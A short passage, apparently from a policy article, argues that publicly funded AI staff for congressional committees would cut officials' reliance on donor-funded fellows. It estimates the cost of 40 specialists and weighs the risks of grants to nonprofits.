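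**Public money for expertise** would make officials less reliant on experts funded by donors. Horizon's Remco Zwetsloot has said he hopes for a day when fellowships like his "are no longer necessary". Congress could hire 40 AI specialists for its committees for about $6.1 million a year, roughly what Meta spends on lobbying in three months. That assumes $153,000 each, the most Horizon pays for a mid-level fellow's first year. Grants to nonprofits would be riskier because a politician who dislikes a group's advice can threaten its grant, as Cruz's inquiry into the Future of Privacy Forum suggests. Committee staff also depend on politicians, but voters can at least vote those politicians out.
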